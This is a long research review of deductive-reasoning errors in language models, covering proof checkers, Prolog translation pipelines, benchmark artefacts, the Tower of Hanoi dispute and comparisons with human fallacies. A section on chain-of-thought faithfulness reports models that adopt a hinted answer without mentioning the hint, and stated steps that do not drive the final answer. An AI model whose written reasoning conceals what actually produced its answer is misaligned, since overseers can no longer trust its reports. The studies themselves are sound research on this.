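Zheng and colleagues could not measure premature "unknown" answers, because they left out problems whose correct answer was "unknown" and asked the models only for "true" or "false". They note that models often answer "false" when unsure, which is sometimes correct by luck.

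### Proofs that a program can check

If the model writes its derivation in a formal language, nobody has to translate it. ProofGrid's main language, NDL, has a small set of named rules and a list of statements that the proof may use at each point: the premises, any assumption currently in force and everything already derived. The problems are in propositional logic, where letters stand for whole statements and there are no individuals. For example, the task may be to derive "A and B" from "B if and only if A" and B:

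```
premise-1:  B <==> A
premise-2:  B

left-iff on premise-1          gives  B ==> A
mp on (B ==> A), premise-2     gives  A
both on A, B                   gives  A & B
```

On one problem, GPT-5.2 derived `B ==> A` ("B implies A") but cited the rule `right-iff` instead of `left-iff`. A strict checker rejects the proof because `right-iff` yields `A ==> B`. However, `B ==> A` does follow from the premise, so the step is sound and only the rule name is wrong.

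Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a second checker that tolerates such slips. It repairs missing brackets, ignores double negations and accepts "B and A" for "A and B". It stops at the first step whose conclusion doesn't follow from the available statements, or at a rule applied to the wrong kind of formula. The two checkers gave very different results on 400 fairly easy problems:

| Model | Strict checker | Tolerant checker |
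|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 21% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

The average gain across the 24 models was 19 points. Mid-ranked models gained most because their proofs often had a sound plan but were badly written. GPT-4o gained little because its proofs had deeper faults. More than a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs would have failed a strict checker even though the tolerant one found no real error in them.

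For each proof that still failed, the tolerant checker recorded the first error:

| First error | Example or explanation |
|---|---|
| Unreadable text | the model invents its own syntax |
| Statement not available | a step uses something that is not a premise, an active assumption or an earlier result |
| Misapplied rule | from "B implies A" and "not B", the model tries to conclude "not A" |
| Malformed assumption | the model assumes a label such as `A_and_B` instead of a formula |
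| Wrong conclusion | a step, or the whole proof, establishes something other than what the model stated or needed |
| Undefined name | the proof refers to a line that doesn't exist |

The second type is the closest to an omitted subgoal, and a proof by GPT-5 contains a clear case. The problem was to derive "A and C" from four premises:

```
premise-1:  (B <==> C) ==> (C & (B | ~A))
premise-2:  B ==> A
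premise-3:  A ==> ~(B ==> ~C)
premise-4:  (A ==> B) & (~C | A)
```

Here `~` means "not" and `|` means "or". The hard part is proving A. Suppose A is false. Then B is false by premise 2, and C is false by the second half of premise 4. B and C have the same truth value, so premise 1 makes C true, which is a contradiction. So A must be true, and C follows from premise 3.

GPT-5 spent most of its plan showing that A implies C, which is easy. To derive A, it considered the two cases of "not C, or A." In the case where C is false, it stated A without deriving it, and the checker reported that A was not available. A reader of GPT-5's English summary could easily miss this error, because the summary only mentions the two cases.

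The first errors of stronger models tended to be logical, while weaker models more often made errors in the form of the proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou take this as a sign that models first learn to imitate the look of a proof, then to follow its syntax, and only later are limited by their reasoning. They acknowledge that the evidence for the last stage is thin. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 99% of the problems, which left only about four failures to classify. An early syntax error also hides any logical error after it, so weaker models may make many more logical errors than their first errors suggest.

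### Substitution in a formal proof

With no individuals in the problems, a model can't choose a wrong one, but another ProofGrid task does require substitution. It uses a Hilbert system, which has only modus ponens and three axioms. The axioms are templates in which any formula can replace p, q and r:

```
axiom 1:  p ==> (q ==> p)
axiom 2:  (p ==> (q ==> r)) ==> ((p ==> q) ==> (p ==> r))
axiom 3:  (~p ==> ~q) ==> ((~p ==> q) ==> p)
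```

OpenAI's o4-mini used them to prove that if "not A" implies A, then A is true:

| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `~A ==> ((~A ==> ~A) ==> ~A)` | axiom 1, `{p/~A, q/(~A ==> ~A)}` |
| 2 | line 1 `==> ((~A ==> (~A ==> ~A)) ==> (~A ==> ~A))` | axiom 2, `{p/~A, q/(~A ==> ~A), r/~A}` |
| 3 | `(~A ==> (~A ==> ~A)) ==> (~A ==> ~A)` | modus ponens on lines 2 and 1 |
| 4 | `~A ==> (~A ==> ~A)` | axiom 1, `{p/~A, q/~A}` |
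| 5 | `~A ==> ~A` | modus ponens on lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | `(~A ==> ~A) ==> ((~A ==> A) ==> A)` | axiom 3, `{p/A, q/A}` |
| 7 | `(~A ==> A) ==> A` | modus ponens on lines 6 and 5 |

Each line is easy to check, but the writer has to find substitutions that make the pieces fit. Even with a lenient checker, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 71% of 200 such problems, GPT-5.2 solved 39%, and no other model solved more than 23%, though these problems were shorter than the NDL problems that almost all of the best models had solved. When the strongest models misused modus ponens, they most often combined "p implies q" with a formula that was not p. A program can identify this matching error here without judging what the model meant.

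### Steps that models reject when they see them alone

In a third ProofGrid task, models wrote proofs for 300 harder problems. Each step lists the statements it relies on but names no rule, and it is correct if its conclusion follows from those statements. In one incorrect step, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred A10 from "A8 or A10" and A8, but both of those statements can be true while A10 is false.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou picked one faulty step from each flawed proof written by nine of the strongest models. They showed each step by itself to the model that had written it and asked whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all 928 steps, and each model rated its own errors below 2 on average on a difficulty scale from 1 to 5. Since every step was faulty, a model that rejected everything would also have scored 100%. But the models also supplied counterexamples (truth values that make the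 listed statements true and the conclusion false), which a model can't produce by always answering no.

They summarize the inconsistency in an "epistemic stability index". If f is the share of a model's 300 proofs that contain a step the model later rejects, the index is

```
index = 1 - log(1 + 5f) / log(6)
```

A model that never contradicts itself scores 1, and one that does so in every proof scores 0. In between, the logarithm makes small shares count for more:

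| Model | Proofs with a rejected step | Share of 300 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |

Because the index uses a logarithm, it is not a probability. GPT-5.2's index is 0.62, but the chance that one of its proofs conflicts with its own judgement is 19%, the share in the third column, not the nearly 40% that Arkoudas and Batzoglou infer. Likewise, five models have an index below 0.5, but only two contradicted themselves in more than half of their proofs.

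The faulty steps were clustered in certain proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an estimated 1,659 of them, about 18 per faulty proof, while GPT-5.2 wrote 138, or between two and three per faulty proof. If every line had the same chance of error, the faulty steps would be spread more evenly. Some may be lookup errors, in which the model cites the wrong premise. For example, one invalid step cites premise 16 but would have been valid with premise 15. Models can similarly match a name in a list to the wrong individual.

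### Handing the deduction to a solver

When a model both reads a problem and derives the answer, a wrong answer could come from either task. One way to separate them is to let the model only translate the problem into a program and have a solver run it. If the solver is sound and the answer is wrong, the mistake must be in the program, where someone can look for it line by line. Suppose a model translates the recursive ancestor rule with two arguments swapped:

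```
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), ancestor(Y, Z).
```

To prove `ancestor(ann, cal)`, the solver must now prove `ancestor(cal, bob)`, which nothing supports, so it finds no derivation. The search was complete and the fault is in one line, although the result looks like a premature "unknown".

Mensfelt and colleagues built PrologMCP, a server through which a language model can load a Prolog program, run queries, and inspect and repair the program if something fails. On 400 PARARULE-Plus problems, GPT-4.1 was 76.2% accurate when it answered in a single word and 100% accurate when it wrote the program and Prolog did the deduction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reached 100%. So GPT-4.1 could read every problem, and its 95 one-word errors probably came from having no room to write out the deduction. With Prolog, GPT-4.1 also used about a third as many output tokens as the reasoning model o4-mini and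 took 4 seconds instead of 11.

The translation was very easy because PARARULE-Plus consists of sentences such as "All quiet people are smart", and the model was instructed to translate them one by one without trying to solve the problem. Every program loaded at the first attempt, so the experiment didn't test the repair tools.

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on more varied material, allowing each only one attempt. On ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and a set of ordering puzzles, the solver made little difference to four strong models from 2025. Their average accuracy changed by between −0.25 and +0.63 points. Earlier studies had reported gains of 11.6 points for GPT-4 and 18.7 for GPT-4o on ProofWriter, though with retries that Wang and colleagues ruled out. A gap opened on their own generated stories as the derivations grew longer:

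| Steps needed | Chain of thought | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

The solver's logic is as reliable at step 17 as at step 1, so the fall in the right-hand column must come from the translation or the text. Longer problems have more sentences to translate, and one bad translation can break the chain of deduction. On the longest problems, 77 of the solver version's 79 errors were on queries that the premises settle, and only two were on undetermined queries. The system guessed at random when the solver rejected a program, so frequent rejections would have caused more errors on undetermined queries. Most of the faulty programs must therefore have run normally but lacked a link in the chain.

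Irrelevant facts and rules lowered the accuracy of both methods, but the solver's fell less. As Wang and colleagues added more of them, chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.0% and solver accuracy fell from 86.7% to 83.7%. They acknowledge that the comparison may favour the solver because the stories began as formal logic. They also discarded any story on which a language model's answer disagreed with the solver's, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

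### What goes wrong in translation

The most common fault in these programs was a duplicate predicate, where the model gives one property two names. In a FOLIO problem that Zheng and colleagues examined, one sentence says that Brian Winter became a referee observer and another is about referees who become referee observers. GPT-4o used a different predicate for this property in each sentence. The two predicates don't unify, so any derivation that needs both sentences fails. The solver gives no warning, because a program with two unconnected predicates is valid.

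Other translations change the meaning of a single sentence. GPT-4o turned "a gorpus, a sterpus, a numpus, or a gorpus" into a statement that Alex is all of them. In a sentence about a song by the boy band BtoB 4u, it left out that BtoB 4u is a boy band, which the derivation needed. In one rule it applied the quantifier "for all x" only to the conditions, so the x in the conclusion no longer referred to the same person.

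Some models can solve problems that they can't translate into formulas. GPT-5-nano got 98.8% of the ProofWriter problems right with a chain of thought and 45.0% with the solver. The small DeepSeek-R1 models kept solving the problems in prose when Wang and colleagues asked for formulas. A wrong answer from a solver pipeline therefore doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the problem.

A method may also select a translation because it gives the expected answer. MATP compares the prover's verdict on the conclusion with the answer key and, if they differ, has GPT-4o translate everything again, up to three attempts in total. This catches many bad translations, but it accepts faulty ones that happen to agree with the key and rejects correct ones when the key is wrong. Zheng and colleagues found several FOLIO problems with wrong labels. They also excluded about 32% of the FOLIO responses, against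 about 1% on the other two test sets, so their FOLIO results cover only the responses that were easier to translate.

Shared software can introduce errors. On ProofWriter, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each averaged 98.66% with a solver, which is 592 of 600 problems, and DeepSeek's model scored 0.05 points lower. Models from four companies are unlikely to score this similarly through independent mistakes, so they probably failed on the same eight problems for a common reason. A more likely cause than wrong labels is the step that converts the models' formulas into Prolog. It turns "not" into default negation, but ProofWriter's "unknown" answers depend on distinguishing what is false from what can't be derived. Wrong labels can't fully explain the failures, because GPT-5 averaged 99.57% on these problems with worked examples and no solver.

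### When the test creates the error

A benchmark's own conventions can turn a sound derivation into a counted error. PARARULE-Plus does so with its peculiar reading of "not", which in a rule checks only the given facts. One problem asks whether Charlie is smart, and these are the rules that matter:

```
kind(X)  :- not dull(X).
smart(X) :- kind(X).
```

The problem doesn't state that Charlie is dull, but its other rules make `dull(charlie)` derivable. The answer therefore depends on what "not" checks:

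| Statement | "not" checks only the given facts | "not" checks everything derivable |
|---|---|---|
| `dull(charlie)` | derivable | derivable |
| condition `not dull(charlie)` | holds | fails |
| `kind(charlie)` | derivable | not derivable from this rule |
| `smart(charlie)` | true | false |

The answer key follows the left-hand column and gives "true", as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its reasoning mode. OpenAI's o4-mini treated `dull(charlie)` as a subgoal, derived it, and answered "false", in line with the right-hand column. Prolog would never finish on this problem, because some of the rules are circular. Mensfelt and colleagues call o4-mini's answer a reasoning failure. The prompt had explained the unusual reading, so o4-mini did fail to follow an instruction, but its deduction followed the standard reading. A count of deduction errors that includes this answer therefore also measures instruction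 following.

The convention also treats "not" inconsistently. A "not" in the question covers everything derivable, so "Charlie is not dull" is false as the question but true as a condition of a rule.

Only 21 of the 400 problems were such cases. The two readings gave different answers to 6 of them, and Prolog's usual procedure would never finish on the other 15. All five errors that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made without its reasoning mode, and o4-mini's single error, were on these 21 problems, compared with only 3 of GPT-4.1's 95 errors. This sample therefore mostly measured how well the strongest models followed an unusual definition, although it did measure deduction for GPT-4.1.

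Mensfelt and colleagues went on to collect 200 problems of this kind, the harder set on which the reasoning models fell to 95% and 94%. With Prolog doing the deduction, Claude scored 100% and GPT-4.1 99%. The prompt had told them to record each given fact a second time under the predicate `initially` and to check every "not" in a rule against those records:

```
kind(X) :- not initially(dull, X).
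```

The models only had to apply this procedure to each sentence, whereas the reasoning models had to apply the unusual definition consistently through a whole derivation. The right answer to all 200 problems was "false", so a program that always answered "false" would also have scored 100%.

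## What the errors show about whether models reason

People often take errors like these as evidence about what language models are. With DeepSeek-R1's answer to the coptic_church problem as the example, the argument would run like this:

1. The model failed a derivation that was within its means.
2. Its chain of thought shows where it went wrong.
3. The chain of thought reflects how the model produced its answer.
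4. A system that applies rules would not fail in this way.
5. So the model matches patterns and does not reason.

Here, a model matches patterns when it continues a text the way similar texts continued in training, and it applies rules when it follows a procedure that works for any individuals and predicates, familiar or not.

Linguists have long been wary of inferring from a bad result that an ability is missing. In 1965 Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with limited memory and attention. Someone who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. To conclude from a model's error that it can't reason, one has to show that the error was more than a lapse of this kind.

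### Was the task within the model's means?

DeepSeek-R1 solved nearly all of ASPBench's entailment problems, so it could probably have done the coptic_church derivation. It is much less clear that the models could have solved the problems in the best-known version of the argument, which came from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size could be increased one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

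The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles and solved almost none beyond a certain size. Near that size they also wrote less, although they had tokens to spare. For the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle about swapping rows of checkers, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, but the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that such models fail to develop generalizable reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity.

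Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the experiment. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat with three seats can't bring six or more pairs across, and the models scored zero for not solving them. Long Hanoi solutions might also exceed what a model can write. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, which gives these lengths against a limit of 64,000 tokens:

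| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | no |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | no |

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The objection about length is weaker, since most models collapsed before nine disks, when the answer still fit easily within the output limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop because they misjudge how much they can write. But stopping early would not explain wrong moves, and with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255.

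Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting from the position reached so far. This removed the problem of length, but the model still ran into trouble at around eight disks. When they limited River Crossing to solvable puzzles, Gemini handled as many as 100 pairs in a boat with four seats. A puzzle of that size takes 197 trips but no search, because one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of trips work. Gemini also had little difficulty with the two-seat puzzles, which are solvable for up to three pairs, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed with three. Claude's failure at that size therefore reflects its own limits more than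 a limit of reasoning models in general.

After these corrections, the Hanoi result still stands for models of 2025, which could write a program for the method but could not carry it out by hand for 255 moves. It is unclear how much this proves, because small error rates add up over 255 moves, as they do in the seqBench mazes, and a model that gets nearly every step right can still fail almost every time. As in those mazes, though, errors also began earlier in the longer problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

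### Does the chain of thought show how the answer came about?

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes two definitions of faithfulness. The weaker one requires only that the steps and solution be correct, but a model could write correct steps after settling on the answer by other means. The stronger one requires that changing a written step changes the answer accordingly. For example, suppose Ann is an ancestor of Bob and a model has written "Bob is an ancestor of Cal". If an experimenter changes Cal to Dan, the model should conclude that Ann is an ancestor of Dan.

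Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran such a test on lookups of two to six links, with made-up words for the individuals. For each link, they changed one fact in the prompt, let the model write the altered step, and copied its internal state at that step into the original run. They then checked whether the final answer switched to the one the altered step implied. For Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, it switched in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they copied the state at a random position. Changing the fact in the prompt switched the answer only 83% of the time, so the written step accounted for most of the effect of changing the fact.

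The same model's answers followed 88.2% of edits to the written text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much the written steps matter. The internal copying may understate it, because it changes one layer and sometimes cuts a name short. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps much less, and the share fell from 68% with two links to 30% with six. Its text was therefore least informative on the longest problems, where readers would most want to rely on it.

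A model can be more likely to carry an error through to its answer when the problem is harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step of a correct chain of thought, deleted the rest and made the model continue. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of error made little difference. On hard arithmetic, altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, about 16 times as often as on school mathematics. On easy problems, the model usually answered correctly despite the altered step. It may never have used its own text, or it may have checked the step against the problem, as a careful person would.

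These results are a problem for the argument because two of its premises are hard to satisfy together. The derivation must be easy enough for the model to do, but hard enough that the model depended on what it wrote.

One study used deduction problems. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put a wrong entity into one step of a PrOntoQA proof, removed the later steps, and measured how much the right answer's lead over its rivals shrank:

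```
loss = (lead before - lead after) / |lead before| × 100
```

After the change, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 84% of its lead and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B lost 21%, while Gemma 2 9B's lead grew by 53%. Gemma was right 99% of the time on these problems, so it evidently didn't need the proof to reach the answer. An error in Llama's text is therefore probably a cause of what follows, but an error in Gemma's text might not be. Each figure comes from only 100 problems, and none of these models is recent.

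Individual cases support the same conclusion. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measures how committed a model is to its answer after each written step. On one logical deduction problem, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 wrote six steps without any change in this measure. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that writes an error in one step and later uses the right value without mentioning a correction. The written error then has no effect on the later steps.

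The figures that alarm people most come from a different kind of test. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and when a model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Reasoning models mention it in only 1% to 20% of cases, according to results cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this check can mislead, because a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. A failed derivation contains no hint, so the question there is whether the model used the intermediate results it wrote. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, finds evidence that models use written steps as an external memory and also run parallel shortcuts that bypass them.

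DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning never mentions that the rocks rule might apply to Matthew. An experimenter could test whether this omission caused the wrong answer by adding the line "`-preamble(matthew)` holds" where the model gave up and letting it continue. If the model still answered "unknown", the written reasoning would not be the real explanation for the error.

### A rule-follower that misses derivations

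Even if the first three premises hold, the argument still depends on the claim that a system that applies rules would not fail in this way. A thought experiment counts against that claim.

A correct Prolog interpreter could be modified to abandon any branch deeper than four rule applications and to answer "unknown" when no branches remain. The coptic_church derivation has depth 5, so the modified interpreter would stop too soon and answer "unknown", even though it applied rules throughout and every step was valid.

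Someone could reply that DeepSeek-R1 did not run out of depth, since it gave up on a rule after trying one individual. Prolog can do that too. The language has an instruction called the cut, written `!`, which discards the alternatives not yet tried:

```
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), !, ancestor(Z, Y).
```

If `parent(ann, eve)` comes before `parent(ann, bob)`, this version of the recursive rule picks Eve, never tries Bob and fails to prove `ancestor(ann, cal)`, even though Prolog is still applying rules.

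The premise could be repaired by making it about patterns of error instead of single errors. A limited interpreter and a system that goes by resemblance to its training text should respond differently to changes in a problem:

| Change | Interpreter with a depth limit | System that goes by resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Rename individuals and predicates | same answers | worse when names are unfamiliar or misleading |
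| Reorder facts and rules | same answers, unless it also has a time limit | worse in unusual orders |
| Use premises that contradict common knowledge | same answers | drifts towards common knowledge |
| Lengthen the derivation | perfect up to the limit, then always "unknown" | depends on how common such problems are |
| Allow more steps | finds longer derivations | little gain |

Changing the order of the rules is the least useful of these tests. Prolog tries rules from top to bottom, so with limited time it can miss a derivation because the right rule came last. InstructGPT's trouble with reversed rules therefore doesn't show whether it reasons.

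Problems with familiar content separate the two better, because an interpreter has no knowledge of the world. In one problem, the premises left open whether the Picuris Mountains were in Texas, but GPT-5.2 answered "false" to the conclusion that they were. A search that stopped early could not have produced that answer. Limited search also makes it hard to explain why names affect answers. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, renaming changed about a third of the answers, twice as many as other harmless edits did. On ASPBench, though, the strongest models did about equally well with codes and with words.

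The number of correct moves a model makes before an error can have more than one explanation. In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web. Lawsen notes instead that each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, whereas other puzzles offer many possible moves at each point, so a solver has to search. The result fits both explanations, but someone could test them with a new puzzle that needs as little search as Hanoi and doesn't appear on the web.

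A model may also apply rules in some cases and match patterns in others. The small network that learned to look up variables kept its early shortcut and used the lookup procedure only where the shortcut failed. Large models probably contain many more mixtures of this kind.

### Fixed limits, poor planning or too little room

Three accounts of the errors have serious support, and they disagree about what would remove them.

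In *Comprehension Without Competence*, where "competence" means reliable execution, Zhang Zhang argues that the limits lie in the design of language models, for three reasons. First, training gives each token one representation that has to serve every context. Llama 2, for example, continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Second, attention can only blend what is already in the text, so another part of the network has to supply new results such as 43 × 78 = 3354, and it does so from stored patterns. Third, training treats descriptions of a method and executions of it as two unrelated kinds of text. Claude Sonnet 4 explained correctly how to compare decimals but still said 9.11 was larger than 9.9.

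Zhang extends this to relations, where a model has to assign "Alice" to a variable before it can apply a rule such as "if X is Y's parent, then Y is X's child". The account is useful because it predicts the oddest finding in the Hanoi dispute, that models can write out the method but do no better when the prompt includes it.

Zhang's argument is weakest for deduction at the step about new results, because attention can copy every name and predicate in `ancestor(ann, cal)` from the prompt, whereas a product is a token that the question doesn't contain. Zhang also wrongly places multiplication outside TC0, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with gates that count their inputs. He concedes that written steps add computing power, citing a proof that a transformer with T intermediate steps can solve anything that a circuit of size T can. His claims concern models without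 tools or written reasoning, mostly older ones such as Llama 2 and GPT-4.

A second theory is that models take sound steps but plan badly. Saparov and He proposed it in 2022, and the search experiments with small transformers support it. So do GPT-5.5's errors on JustLogic, which were mostly premature "uncertain" answers like those of the depth-limited interpreter. The theory does not easily explain invalid steps, which appeared in about three quarters of Qwen3-8B's puzzle attempts. On ProofGrid, however, strong models rejected their own faulty steps when shown those steps alone, so at least some invalid steps are lapses by models that can tell valid steps from invalid ones.

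According to the third account, models can reason, but show it only when they have enough room to write or a program to help. GPT-4.1 went from 76% to 100% on PARARULE-Plus when Prolog did the deduction, and Lawsen's 15-disk programs are also consistent with this account. Shojaee and colleagues object that this measures the wrong thing. A student who uses software to do the integrals in an exam may give the right answers without understanding integration, and the Hanoi program is probably in the training data. The objection is strong when the tool does the reasoning being tested. With Prolog, GPT-4.1 only had to translate sentences, so its perfect score doesn't measure its own deduction.

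But the objection applies only to tools that already contain the solution. Shojaee and colleagues themselves accept that tool use is informative when no known program solves the problem and the model has to work one out.

### People also stop early and drop alternatives

If a missed derivation proved that a system does not reason, people would not reason either. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, gave five open models 12 problems about marbles that psychologists had earlier given to people. Two annotators read all 300 responses. One problem has these premises:

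- There is a pink marble if and only if there is an olive one.
- If there is an olive marble, there is a brown one.
- There is either a brown marble or a black one, but not both.

Llama 2 70B had to decide whether it followed that there is either a pink marble or a black one, but not both. It assumed a pink marble, derived olive and then brown, ruled out black, and answered "true". It never considered a box without a pink marble. Such a box may hold only a brown marble, so the conclusion does not follow. People also make the mistake of checking only one half of an "either, or". In other responses, the models drew only the most immediate inferences from an assumption and then wrote that they could not definitively say whether the conclusion followed, which amounts to a premature "unknown".

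The models were less accurate than the people in the earlier experiment. Their answers were right between 40% and 57% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and their reasoning was sound in at most 32% of responses. The people solved all 12 problems, though not always for the right reasons. They had pencil and paper, and their most common strategy was to draw a diagram of the possibilities, which no model did. None of the five models was a reasoning model, so the accuracy gap is out of date, and the similarity of the errors is the more lasting result.

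Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested that similarity with a theory that predicts human errors. The erotetic theory (from the Greek for "question") holds that people treat a premise with alternatives as a question and use the next premise to pick an answer, dropping whatever fits it less well. For example:

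- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

In an earlier study, 60% of people agreed that Mary must have an ace. She might not, since Sally could have a king even if the alternative about John is the true one. People discard that alternative because the king matches the first one.

The researchers generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a wrong answer and gave them to 38 models, the strongest of them from early 2025. On average the models reasoned correctly on 41%. Models that users rated higher in side-by-side chatbot comparisons were no more accurate, but a larger share of their errors were the ones the theory predicts for people. The correlation between rating and this share was a modest 0.36. Reversing the order of the premises corrected many of these errors, including half of those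 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68% of those by GPT-4.5. The theory can account for this, since someone who hears about Sally's king first has no alternatives to discard yet. Some of the improvement would probably have come from asking the same question again, because models' answers vary.

Dropping an alternative too early leads to different answers in different problems. In the card problem it produces an unwarranted "yes", while DeepSeek-R1's early rejection of the rocks rule produced an unwarranted "unknown". The errors that people and models share don't prove a shared cause, because models learn from text that people wrote, fallacies included. Richardson and colleagues claim only that the errors overlap, but the overlap is enough to refute the idea that only systems that don't reason make such errors.

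### Machine-checked proofs

The strongest evidence on the other side is the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and then OpenAI released on November 23, 2026, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant takes fairly few operations to compute even for large tables. The theorem states that no formula-like procedure of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of operations that grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

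Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Lean also checks every substitution, so a variable cannot have two values and a rule cannot apply to the wrong kind of object. The proofs are therefore long derivations with none of the kinds of errors described in the earlier sections. Nobody had proved the theorem before, so the models could not have copied a proof from their training text. Whether or not this process counts as reasoning, it is hard to describe as failing to apply rules to new cases.

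The implications for one unaided derivation depend on how much a checker can repair. Suppose that a proof has 1,000 steps and that each step a model writes has a 90% chance of being valid. An attempt without help will almost certainly contain an error. If a checker rejects each invalid step at once and allows ten tries per step, the chance that at least one step fails all ten tries is about one in ten million. A model that gets about one step in ten wrong can therefore still produce perfect finished proofs, and those proofs don't show the failed attempts.

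A checker helps much less with planning. It accepts valid steps that lead nowhere, such as the conclusion that Alice has fur and sheds. It doesn't identify the individual or lemma that the proof needs, or show that a rule the model abandoned was the right one. Making many attempts helps, since one of them may take the right branch, but a long proof has far too many branches for luck alone to be enough. The proofs are therefore better evidence about how well language models search, which is supposed to be their weakness, than about how accurate their single steps are.

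Another result suggests that models do not always need the checker to find a proof. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (OpenAI, October 2026) dates the proof to October 18 and its Lean version to the next day. A proof with a serious gap would probably have taken longer to translate, though the translation may have repaired small gaps.

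This is compatible with the finding that GPT-5.5 was right only 67% of the time on Prolog queries of depth 20. The models in that test answered once, without tools, and had to decide whether a derivation existed. A proof checker doesn't test that decision, because a failed proof attempt in Lean leaves the question open. On a deduction test, the model has to answer and may say "unprovable" too soon. A system could settle famous conjectures and still do this often. Finding out would require giving the models behind the November proofs the depth-20 queries, allowing one attempt at each, and counting the wrong answers of "unprovable".
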